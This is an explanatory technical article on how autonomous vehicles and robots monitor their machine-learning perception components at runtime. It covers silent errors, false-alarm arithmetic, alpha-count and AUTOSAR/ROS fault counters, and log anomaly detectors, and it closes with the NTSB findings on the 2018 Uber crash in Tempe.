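# Health monitoring of machine-learning components in autonomous systems: error counts and monitor models

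## What a runtime monitor must decide

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots rely on machine-learning models to interpret their sensor data. A neural network might find pedestrians in a camera image or read a speed sign. Health monitoring of such a model means assessing, while the system runs, whether the model's latest output is safe to act on. The model being assessed is the monitored model. A monitor is anything that assesses it, from a timer of a few lines of code to a second neural network, and a monitor that is itself a trained model is a monitor model. If the monitor finds the output unreliable, it raises an alarm and the system switches to a fallback, which may be to slow down, stop, hand control to a person or use a simpler controller.

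The judgement is hard because the monitor has no correct answers to compare with the model's output at runtime. During development, people label test images by drawing boxes around the pedestrians, and a program compares the model's boxes with theirs and counts the mistakes. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes runtime monitoring as checking performance without such labels. The model's accuracy on test images is a poor substitute, because it is an average over images that resemble the training data, and a robot may meet weather, light or objects that neither set contained. The lack of labels also makes monitors harder to evaluate. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers have to record every frame and sensor value and label them afterwards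 to learn which alarms were justified.

### Errors that raise no signal

Ordinary software often signals its own failures. A program that tries to open a missing file raises an exception, a lidar driver that waits too long for a scan reports a timeout, and a range check rejects a wheel speed of 900 km/h. These mechanisms work because a programmer could specify in advance what a valid result looks like.

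A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, so it turns any image of the right dimensions into a list of numbers of the right length. A classifier for 40 kinds of traffic sign typically converts that list into 40 scores that add up to one, and its answer is the sign with the highest score. It gives an answer even when the lens cap is on and the image shows no sign. A wrong output that triggers no error or warning is called a silent error.

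According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), learned components are harder to check than conventional ones because their specification is a set of training examples rather than a written functional specification. That set is always incomplete, and it is unclear how anyone would specify formally that an image contains a car. Missed objects are the clearest example of the resulting problem. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) studies a network that finds road users in lidar scans and gives the example of a cyclist near the edge of the sensor's field of view whom the network misses entirely. The planning software then receives a plausible list of objects that omits the cyclist.

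The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree, because a wrong formula in a hand-written program can also produce a number without raising an error. Dependability engineers have had terms for this for decades. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the moment when the delivered service departs from correct service. It calls an error without an error message "latent" and a failure without a warning "unsignaled". Its term "silent failure" means that the component delivers nothing at all, which a simple timeout catches, whereas a silent error in the sense used here is a wrong output that arrives on time and looks normal.

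A further distinction has shaped the safety standards for cars. ISO (2022), in its standard 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without the malfunctions of electronics and software covered by the older standard ISO 26262. It calls the cause a functional insufficiency: either the specification left something out, or the design cannot perform well enough in the situation at hand. For example, a pedestrian detector trained only on people in summer clothing may miss people in winter coats. The camera and processor work and the program runs as written, but the car may still drive at someone. ISO names machine learning as an area where such causes matter. The distinction is partly a convention, since ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, and Avižienis and colleagues do count an inadequate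 specification as a fault. It still matters in practice for a monitor, because a malfunction often leaves a trace, such as a corrupted message or a failed self-test, while an insufficiency may leave none, since every part worked as designed.

### What a monitor can observe

A runtime monitor has no correct answer to compare the component's output with, so it has to use indirect evidence. The easiest evidence to collect is whether the component is running and producing output on time. A timer that restarts with every output and expires when none arrives will catch a crashed process or an overloaded processor, but it can't detect incorrect output.

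Monitoring health signals takes slightly more effort. These are quantities that software already reports about itself, such as error counts, warning counts and missed deadlines. Vehicles and robots have long added these up and acted when the total passed a limit. A count can reveal a trend across scattered reports, but it includes only the problems that a programmer thought to have the software report, so it misses silent errors.

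The next checks test whether the output is plausible, and they are the first to consider its content. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that looks for flickering, because a real object does not keep vanishing and reappearing in successive video frames. Other checks compare the model's output with data from a different sensor. Lidar data can confirm or contradict the road surface that a network has marked in a camera image, and a second camera with a nearly identical view can reveal that the detector found an object in only one of the two images. These comparisons need geometric information, so they help little with a pure classification task. A flicker test also doesn't catch a detector that misses the same cyclist in every frame, because the detector's output is consistent.

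A monitor can read the model's own confidence with almost no extra computation, but a classifier can be wrong with a high score. Confidence is even less helpful for finding missed objects, because an object that the detector never proposed has no score. Yatbaz and colleagues ranked frames by the detector's highest score, treating a low one as a warning, and the ranking did worse than chance. They suggest this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and therefore have a higher top score.

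A monitor can also examine the model's inputs. Conventional image processing can recognise camera noise, poor lighting or water drops on a lens. A more elaborate method uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained on the same kind of data as the monitored model. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data. A monitor can also compare the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with the patterns that occurred in training. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on which layers to use or how to process their activations. Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results from the early and middle layers of their detector, and adding a later layer made the monitor worse.

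Methods that look for unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss errors, however, because the model may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want monitors scored on whether they catch the model's mistakes, rather than on whether they recognise out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). The National Academies add that a network learns only the features that its training task required. If a new object differs from the known ones in some respect that never varied in training, the network's internal representation of it will look familiar and the novelty detector will not flag it.

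The most laborious option is to build a separate monitor model. Engineers run the monitored model on labelled data, record where it succeeds and fails, and train a second network to predict the outcome. Rahman and colleagues trace the idea to before the rise of deep learning, when researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a human-pose estimator had got an image right. Such a monitor predicts failures directly, but it needs labelled examples of them, which are scarce if the monitored model is accurate, and it makes errors of its own. It can run quickly. The monitor in *TRIM*, which reads activations, takes less than a millisecond on a GPU to summarise a frame, and its prediction network takes a further 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU.

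### How often the alarm is right

Any monitor can go wrong in two ways, by staying quiet during a failure or by raising an alarm when nothing is the matter. Three numbers describe how often. The *detection rate* is the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm; research papers call it recall or true positive rate. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs on which it raises an alarm. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right. Precision depends on how common failures are. With a failure probability *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*,

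precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A camera that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitored model fails on 1 frame in 10,000, it fails on an average of 3.6 frames an hour. A monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% would then raise about 3.4 true alarms an hour (0.95 × 3.6) and about 360 false ones (1% of nearly 36,000). Its precision would be 3.4 out of 363, or 0.9%.

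A false alarm every ten seconds would make most machines useless. If each one slowed the vehicle for five seconds and none overlapped, the vehicle would spend half its time in its fallback mode. Its availability, the share of time in which it does its job, would be 50%. To raise precision to one half in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, roughly as rare as the failures themselves. Accuracy, the share of frames that the monitor labels correctly, does not reflect these problems. The monitor in the example is 99% accurate, while one that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

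The example's assumption of 95% detection at a 1% false alarm rate is also generous. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor on 6,019 lidar frames. In 918 of them, the detector had missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. To catch half of those frames, the monitor had to raise false alarms on 24% of the others. To catch 95%, it had to raise them on 76%. At that setting its precision works out at about 18%, far above the example's 0.9%, but only because about 15% of the test frames contained failures, compared with 0.01% in the example. If failures occurred in 1 in 10,000 frames, the same monitor would produce some 27,000 false alarms an hour. Yatbaz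 and colleagues used only simple statistics of the activations and offer the result as a supervisory signal that takes little computation, so other monitors may do better. Their result does suggest that those assumed rates are hard to achieve when the failures are missed objects.

### Waiting for a second opinion

One possible remedy is to act only after three consecutive alarms. If false alarms occurred independently in each frame, the probability of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the 360 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every 28 hours. With a 95% chance of detection per frame, the monitor would catch a failure lasting exactly three frames 86% of the time (0.95³). The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, in which time a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 6 metres.

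The three-frame rule works only if failures persist from frame to frame and false alarms do not, although both come from the same camera looking at almost the same scene a tenth of a second later. If failures were independent from frame to frame, three in succession would occur about once in 3,000 years of driving, and the rule would miss practically all failures. But a low sun or a wet road that confuses the monitor in one frame will usually still be there in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 360 false alarms in an hour fall into about 36 runs averaging ten frames, and about 29 of those runs last at least three frames. The vehicle would then react to a false alarm every two minutes, rather than once in 28 hours, as it would if false alarms were independent.

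The same dependence can be useful. Perception often fails gradually, as one object moves behind another or a scene grows crowded. Yatbaz and colleagues criticise earlier lidar monitors for treating every frame in isolation. When they gave their own monitor a short sequence of frames instead of a single frame, its false alarm rate at 95% detection fell modestly, from 82% to 76%.

Repeated checking also causes false alarms when the checks run only once a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examines statistical tests that compare each day's batch of input data with a reference set. One common measure, the population stability index, raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when the batches held fewer than 200 samples. A stricter criterion that accounts for the number of tests substantially reduced false alarms from three other methods, but it also made them less sensitive to real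 change.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to work. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the failure it warns of, and how much a system needs depends on its fallback. If the fallback is to brake to a stop, a car travelling at 20 metres a second and slowing at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), illustrates the problem of too little lead time. It includes a monitor that should recognise when poor visibility degrades the cameras and then warn the driver. In the crashes that the US road-safety regulator reviewed (NHTSA, 2026), the monitor either did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In further crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of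 a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's summary at the close of its preliminary evaluation lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency then opened a deeper investigation, so these findings are not final.

Published lead times need careful reading because researchers measure them between different moments. *ReAP* (2026), on monitors for robot arms, subtracts the time of the first alarm from the time the failure began, divides by the length of the run, and averages over the failures the monitor caught. This average excludes missed failures, so a monitor that caught only one failure in ten, but very early, would score very well. Another AI model estimates when each failure began. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) calls an alarm early if it comes before the shortest time in which any run completed the task. A designer would want to know whether the alarm comes before the failure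 becomes unrecoverable, and the paper cautions that an alarm that is early by its definition may not.

### Five questions for the designer

Ferreira and colleagues organize the design of a safety monitor for perception around five questions: which threats it should address (new kinds of object, fog, a damaged sensor, deliberate attack), what requirements follow from the safety objectives of the whole machine, how it will detect an unsafe output, how the system will react, and how the result will be evaluated. Emergency braking may itself be dangerous on a motorway, and a human driver may need too long to take over, yet they find that most studies stop at detection and do not examine the reaction. They also want monitors evaluated inside the complete system, because a detection rate counts all errors equally, even though mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives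 and missing a pedestrian can kill someone.

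## Counting faults in vehicle and robot software

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers had to balance missed failures against false alarms long before cars used neural networks. They could not tell from one wrong result what had caused it. A *transient* fault, such as a burst of electrical interference, comes from outside the component and does no lasting damage. An *intermittent* fault, such as a cracked solder joint, is inside the component and keeps coming back. A *permanent* fault never goes away. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) cites measurements in which transient faults were between 4 and 1,000 times as frequent as permanent ones. According to the paper, airlines and telephone companies commonly replace modules that the repair shop then finds to be sound. Replacing sound modules on a spacecraft could use up its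 spares.

The usual remedy is count-and-threshold, which in its simplest form counts consecutive errors. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025) describes software that chooses among redundant inputs to a controller. The software keeps a count for each input unit, resets it to zero if the fault clears, and permanently isolates the unit when the count reaches a limit. This rule is easy to specify precisely, but it fails to catch some faulty components. With a limit of three, a unit that repeatedly fails twice and then works once would be wrong two-thirds of the time without being isolated.

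### Alpha-count

A mechanism named alpha-count avoids this problem by letting the count fade after a success instead of erasing it. Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni (2000), in *Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults*, written with Andrea Bondavalli, analysed two versions of it under several patterns of faults. Powell and colleagues (1999), in *GUARDS*, an architecture for dependable real-time computers, give the basic formula. Each component has a score α that starts at 0. After judgement number *L*, the score becomes

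α(*L*) = α(*L* − 1) + 1 if the component gave an error,

α(*L*) = *K* · α(*L* − 1) if it gave a correct result, where 0 < *K* < 1.

The monitor signals when α exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and a component fails in every third cycle. Two successes follow each error, so α falls to *K*² times its value before the next error adds 1.

| Error | Cycle | Score with *K* = 0.9 | Score with *K* = 0.5 |
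|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 4 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| 3rd | 7 | 2.47 | 1.31 |
| 4th | 10 | 3.00 | 1.33 |

With *K* = 0.9 the monitor signals on the fourth error. With *K* = 0.5 the score levels off near 1.33 and the monitor never signals, although the component is wrong in a third of cycles. In general, if an error occurs in every *n*th cycle, the score after each error approaches 1/(1 − *K*ⁿ⁻¹). At *K* = 0.9 this limit is 2.91 for an error in every fifth cycle and 2.44 for one in every sixth, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two error rates.

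*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (De Florio, 2016) repeats a claim by alpha-count's inventors that the score of a component with a permanent or intermittent fault will eventually exceed any finite threshold. The right-hand column of the table is a counterexample in which errors come at regular intervals. The claim holds if errors come at random, because a long enough run of them will eventually occur. For the same reason, a healthy component that suffers random interference will also cross the threshold at some point, so faulty and healthy components differ in how soon they cross it.

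### Delay against false alarms

A dead component produces no successes, so its score rises by 1 every cycle and passes 2.5 on the third, whatever the value of *K*. Only a higher threshold delays that detection. *K* does matter for intermittent faults and for healthy components. If a healthy component errs at random in a share *p* of its cycles, its long-run average score is *p*/((1 − *p*)(1 − *K*)). For an error rate of 1%, that is 0.10 with *K* = 0.9 and 1.01 with *K* = 0.99. Because the score fades more slowly with *K* = 0.99, the monitor can catch a fault that recurs only every 51 cycles, but three unrelated errors spaced 20 cycles apart are enough to cause a false alarm.

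The first paper on alpha-count, *Discriminating fault rate and persistency to improve fault treatment* (1997), evaluated the method by its delay in identifying faulty components and its probability of wrongly flagging correct ones. A follow-up, *A new heuristic to discriminate* (1998), found that using two thresholds improved the results and made tuning easier. A component whose score exceeds the lower threshold leaves service temporarily but can return if it then performs correctly.

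The right setting also depends on faults elsewhere in the machine. GUARDS runs the same task on several parallel computers, called channels, which vote on the result and keep alpha-counts on themselves and on one another. If a majority of channels diagnose one channel as faulty, or it diagnoses itself as faulty, the system disconnects it, restarts it and runs a thorough self-test. The channel rejoins if it passes. Powell and colleagues point out that a high *K* keeps old errors in the score for longer, so two faults at nearly the same time on different channels can produce a wrong diagnosis. With a low *K*, a faulty channel stays in the vote for longer and may help to outvote a correct one. They also consider a threshold so low that every transient fault triggers the long self-test. If another channel fails during that test, too few may remain and the system switches to its safe state, which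 for a vehicle usually means stopping.

*A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), a thesis that De Florio completed in 2000, includes a recovery script for a program that runs as three voting copies and a spare. If a copy fails, the script compares its alpha-count, calculated with *K* = 0.4, with a threshold of 3.0. It restarts the copy if the score is below the threshold, and otherwise stops it and activates the spare. By the formula, the score of a copy that failed in every second judgement would peak at about 1.67, so the script would keep restarting it.

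Pizza and colleagues object that such schemes merge two questions, whether a component is faulty and what to do about it. They propose updating the probability of a permanent fault with Bayes' rule after every test. Suppose a module has 1 chance in 1,000 of being permanently faulty, a faulty module fails half its tests, and a sound one fails 1 in 100 because of transient faults. If no new faults appear between tests, one failed test raises the probability of a permanent fault to about 5%, and a second raises it to 71%. A passed test then lowers it to 56%. Whether 71% justifies a replacement depends on the number of spares and the phase of the mission, which the designer can weigh separately. The method needs failure rates for both kinds of fault, whereas a counter needs only two settings. Pizza and colleagues also show that even an endless series of passed tests does not usually bring the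 probability down to zero, because the fault may be recent or the tests may be unable to detect it.

### Penalties and rewards

Basic alpha-count adds 1 for every error, but a car can do without its door controller for longer than without its brakes. *A Tunable Add-On Diagnostic Protocol for Time-Triggered Systems*, by Serafini, Suri and colleagues, some of them from Audi, Fiat and Airbus, adapts the idea to networks in which each computer, or node, sends its messages in a fixed time slot. Every node records which nodes' messages arrived late, damaged or not at all, and the nodes exchange these records and vote on them. Each node then updates two counters for every other node. A fault sets the reward counter to zero and raises the penalty counter by an amount that depends on how critical the faulty node's tasks are. A round without a fault adds 1 to the reward counter. If the penalty reaches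 its limit, the other nodes ignore the faulty one from then on. If the reward reaches its limit first, both counters return to zero.

Serafini and colleagues derived the penalties from the outage each function can tolerate. One round of messages took 2.5 milliseconds in both the car and the aircraft settings.

| Function | Tolerated outage | Penalty per fault | Penalty limit | Faulty rounds before isolation |
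|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or braking by wire | 20–50 ms | 40 | 197 | 5 |
| Stability control | 100–200 ms | 6 | 197 | 33 |
| Door control | 500–1,000 ms | 1 | 197 | 197 |
| Aircraft flaps and landing gear | 50 ms | 1 | 17 | 17 |

Five faulty rounds take 12.5 milliseconds, and exchanging records takes up to three more rounds, for a total of up to 20 milliseconds, the most a steering system can tolerate. The reward limit was a million rounds, or about 42 minutes. A second error within that time counts as related to the first. At the interference rates that Serafini and colleagues considered, the chance of an unrelated second transient in the same period was below 1%.

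A companion paper gives the probability that a node will reach the penalty limit after its first error. Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri (2007), in *Online Diagnosis and Recovery*, assume that an active fault has a fixed chance *d* of clearing in each round. If *q* is the probability that another error comes before the reward limit, and *n* is the number of faulty rounds needed for isolation, their formula amounts to

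probability of isolation = (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))ⁿ⁻¹.

For a healthy steering node with *n* = 5 and *q* = 1%, the probability of wrongful isolation is 1 in 100 million if each disturbance clears within one round (*d* = 1), but about 1 in 15 if disturbances last two rounds on average (*d* = 0.5). In the second case, a single disturbance can use up several of the five permitted rounds, and the count does not distinguish these from rounds with separate causes. For this reason, Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri warn against checking too often, although checking less often slows the diagnosis.

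The formula also shows how the weights affect a node that really is faulty. Suppose an intermittent fault recurs at random, every ten minutes on average, and clears within a round each time. A steering node with this fault would have a 94% chance of reaching the limit before its counters reset. A door controller would have a 5% chance, because it would need 197 errors without a gap of 42 minutes. That tolerance is deliberate for a door but would be a poor choice for a perception computer classified as a comfort function.

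In this scheme, an isolated node may keep sending messages and can return to service after enough rounds without a fault. It restarts with some penalty already counted against it, so new faults isolate it sooner. Another counter can exclude it permanently after too many attempts to return.

### Debouncing and supervision in cars

Production cars use simpler counters. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers, publishes standards for the basic software in vehicle computers. One standard module, the Diagnostic Event Manager, determines when a reported problem becomes a stored fault code. It first *debounces* the reports, a term from electrical switches, whose contacts bounce briefly when they close. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Diagnostic Event Manager* (2024) allows three methods. In counter-based debouncing, each check reports a provisional pass or failure, and a counter goes up or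 down by configurable steps until it reaches the limit for "failed" or "passed". In time-based debouncing, a provisional result must last for a set time. In the third method, the check does its own filtering and reports only final results.

Such a counter falls by a fixed step after a success, whereas alpha-count shrinks in proportion to its value. If the counter rises by 2 after each failure and falls by 1 after each pass, an error in every third cycle leaves it where it started. If the component fails more often than that, the counter will drift towards the limit, however high the limit is, and if it fails less often, the counter will tend to drift away. The step sizes therefore set the error rate that the manufacturer will tolerate, and the limit mostly sets how long detection takes. The module also handles the response to a fault, including the warning lamp and ageing, which deletes a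 stored fault after enough operating cycles without a recurrence.

Debouncing needs a check that produces reports. AUTOSAR's supervision functions provide some of the most general ones, by watching whether software runs as planned. The programmer places checkpoints in the code, and AUTOSAR's *Explanation of System Health Monitoring* (2022) describes three ways to use them:

- Alive supervision checks that the software runs at the right frequency.
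- Deadline supervision checks that the time between two checkpoints stays within a minimum and a maximum.
- Logical supervision checks that the program passes its checkpoints in the order that the programmer defined.

For a pedestrian detector, alive supervision might require 10 results a second, and deadline supervision might allow 80 milliseconds between receiving an image and producing the list of pedestrians. Logical supervision could check that the software prepared the image before running the network on it. All three checks would pass even if the detector missed a pedestrian in front of the car and returned an empty list.

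AUTOSAR combines the results into one of four statuses. OK means that no supervision failed. FAILED means that alive supervision failed but the number of failed cycles is below a configured tolerance. EXPIRED means that the number has reached the tolerance, or that deadline or logical supervision, which have no tolerance, failed. DEACTIVATED means that a change of operating mode has switched off the supervised software.

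A further component, the System Health Monitor, collects these results from the vehicle's computers and condenses them into health indicators. AUTOSAR has not standardised how to calculate an indicator, but it gives an example for a group of redundant sensors. Their reliability is

α · (agreeing sensors / plausible sensors) − β · (implausible sensors / plausible sensors),

where "agreeing" refers to the value that the software selected and the two weights, unrelated to alpha-count, are for each project to choose. Suppose that there are five sensors, that both weights are 1, and that the selected sensor counts as agreeing with itself. If all five agree, the reliability is 1. If one of them gives a different but plausible value, it is 4/5, or 0.8. If one gives an impossible value, it is 4/4 − 1/4, or 0.75. The example adds a performance level, which is good for OK, medium for FAILED and poor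 for EXPIRED, and it treats the group as available as long as one plausible sensor performs at least at the medium level.

Unlike the supervision functions, this formula depends on content, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. Five cameras that feed copies of the same neural network may all miss the same pedestrian and still score 1.

Other software can attach a health indicator to the data it sends. In one of AUTOSAR's examples, the automated-driving computer sends a planned path, along with the highway pilot's health indicator, to the computer that controls steering and brakes. If the system only assists a driver, it can switch off when the indicator shows poor health and let the driver take over. At higher levels of automation, switching off is not safe, so the receiving computer has to fall back to a reduced but still controlled mode.

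### Diagnostic levels in robot software

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs, again called nodes, exchange messages. A ROS node can publish a diagnostic message containing a level (OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE), a line of text and a list of measured values, such as a temperature or a frame rate. The programmer of each node decides what deserves a warning, so WARN messages from a battery driver and a lidar driver may differ greatly in urgency.

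An aggregator program collects the diagnostic messages from all nodes into a tree and marks an entry as STALE if no update arrives within a time limit, which is five seconds by default. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres in that time, so a driving system needs a shorter limit than a slow warehouse robot.

Autoware, an open-source driving stack that runs on ROS 2, uses these levels to decide whether the vehicle may continue to drive itself. A configuration file arranges the diagnostics in a graph. An "and" element takes the worst level among its inputs and an "or" element takes the best, so a designer can specify that either of two redundant sensors is enough. The driving modes are at the top of the graph. If the element for autonomous driving is no longer at OK, Autoware treats that mode as unavailable, and a handler selects a fallback that the vehicle can still carry out.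 The possible fallbacks are an emergency stop, a gentler "comfortable" stop and, where the developers have enabled it, pulling over.

If a pedestrian detector's output falls from 10 results a second to 3, a frequency check can report ERROR. The graph then passes that level upwards, autonomous driving becomes unavailable and the vehicle stops. The designer has to decide how long the slowdown must last before the check reports it. If a single late result is enough, every brief processor overload will stop the vehicle.

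### What the counts leave out

All these mechanisms depend on health signals, so they miss silent errors, which produce no signal. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had reported no fault. In the fault model of Serafini and colleagues, the receiving node cannot detect the error in a message that arrives on time and in the right format but carries a wrong value, so the error adds no penalty. With alpha-count this can be worse, because the counter records a silent error as a success. Suppose a detector has a score of 2.4, just under a threshold of 2.5 with *K* = 0.9, and then misses a cyclist in ten successive frames without reporting an error. Its score falls to 0.84, so the monitor rates the detector as healthier while it is failing.

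The number of messages is also a poor measure of the number of problems. If a camera cable works loose, the camera driver, image converter, detector, tracker and planner may each report missing data ten times a second, producing 500 messages in ten seconds. A lidar whose mounting has shifted by two degrees may produce one warning or none, though its measurements are now wrong everywhere. Counting at most one error per component per cycle reduces the distortion, and the Diagnostic Event Manager can account for dependencies between events. Both methods require someone to know in advance which reports belong together.

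Software updates can change a fault count while the risk stays the same. For example, if a lidar driver has always silently retried failed reads and a new version logs a warning at each retry, a vehicle that used to produce no warnings may produce 200 an hour, although the lidar works as before. An update can also hide a problem. Raising a timeout from 50 to 100 milliseconds will reduce the number of timeout errors, but the planner will then accept older data. Engineers therefore need to recheck a threshold tuned on one release when the next one arrives.

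Even an accurate error count means little without a denominator, such as hours driven. Twelve localisation errors may be alarming in one hour of driving and unremarkable in a thousand hours. Driving time may be the wrong denominator, though, because a check that runs only in tunnels will report nothing in a month without tunnels. Emissions diagnostics in cars address this problem with the in-use monitor performance ratio, which the Diagnostic Event Manager supports. The ratio divides the number of times a check had the conditions it needs to find a fault by the number of times the car was driven in a qualifying way. A fleet operator who compares error counts between cities needs a similar figure, or the city with the most driving will appear to have the worst software.

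Finally, a crashed component logs nothing. If a node crashes with an alpha-count of 2.4, its score stays there because there are no new results to judge. If the monitor treats the absence of an error message as a success, the score falls towards zero and the crashed node soon looks healthy. Timeouts and the STALE level exist to catch this, and the monitor needs the same protection because it can fail too. AUTOSAR calls the central instance of its System Health Monitor a single point of failure and suggests that the other instances detect its failure when its messages stop. A fixed substitute could then take over, though it might be in poor health itself. Alternatively, the remaining instances could choose the healthiest among them, but the vehicle would have no overall health monitoring until they had chosen. Timeouts also miss a camera driver that freezes internally but keeps sending its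 last image with a fresh time stamp, because its messages still arrive on schedule.

### Learning what a normal log looks like

A counter requires someone to decide which messages matter and how many are too many. Learned log-anomaly detectors are designed to avoid this by modelling the log as a whole. DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues published in 2017, was an early and influential example. It strips the variable parts from each message, so that "read 512 bytes from sensor 3" and "read 498 bytes from sensor 1" become the same type of event. A recurrent neural network then learns from normal operation which events tend to follow which. At runtime it ranks the likely next events, and DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual event is not near the top. A separate part of the model checks for unusual values within the messages, such as an operation time much longer than normal.

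Such a detector can flag anomalies that an error count misses. If a localisation node normally logs "map loaded" before "position found" and one day logs only "position found", the error count is still zero, but the sequence is unusual. The detector can also flag a new combination of harmless messages without a programmer having written a rule for it.

Like a detector of unfamiliar images, a model that looks for anomalies in logs can raise false alarms over events that are rare but correct. A software update that rewords messages or changes their order can make normal operation look abnormal until engineers retrain the model. The published results are also less reliable than they first appeared. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) re-examined five such models on four public sets of logs and found that the scores depended heavily on how researchers selected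 the training data and grouped the messages, and on how many anomalies the data contained.

A learned detector can use only the information in the log. If the perception software records only that it processed a frame in 45 milliseconds, a frame with a missed cyclist produces the same entry as a correct one. Logging the number of detected objects would help in some cases, since a sudden drop from six to none is suspicious. But a cyclist whom the network never detected causes no drop, and the log is then the same as for an empty road.

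## The 2018 Tempe crash, in which no fault was reported

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote in its *Preliminary Report* (2018) that the driving system was operating normally, with "no faults or diagnostic messages". The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirmed that the system had reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. But the software had misclassified the woman for more than five seconds before the impact.

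### What the sensors detected

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB reconstructed the software's classifications from the recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
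|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
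| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions kept changing. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal assigned to its class. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

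Most of the reclassifications therefore reset the software's prediction to the woman standing still. When she kept one class long enough for the software to use her movement again, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it. Classifying her correctly would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate a pedestrian's path from their measured speed, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously.

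### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. Within another 0.3 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

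The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Without the delay, the car could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but this alone would have reduced its speed by only about 13 km/h. At the permitted rate of increase, braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres a second, and it was that far from the point of impact roughly 2.3 seconds before the collision. A monitor would have had to raise its alarm by then for the software to stop the car in time.

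The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies expected their radars to interfere with each other and because the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

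The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

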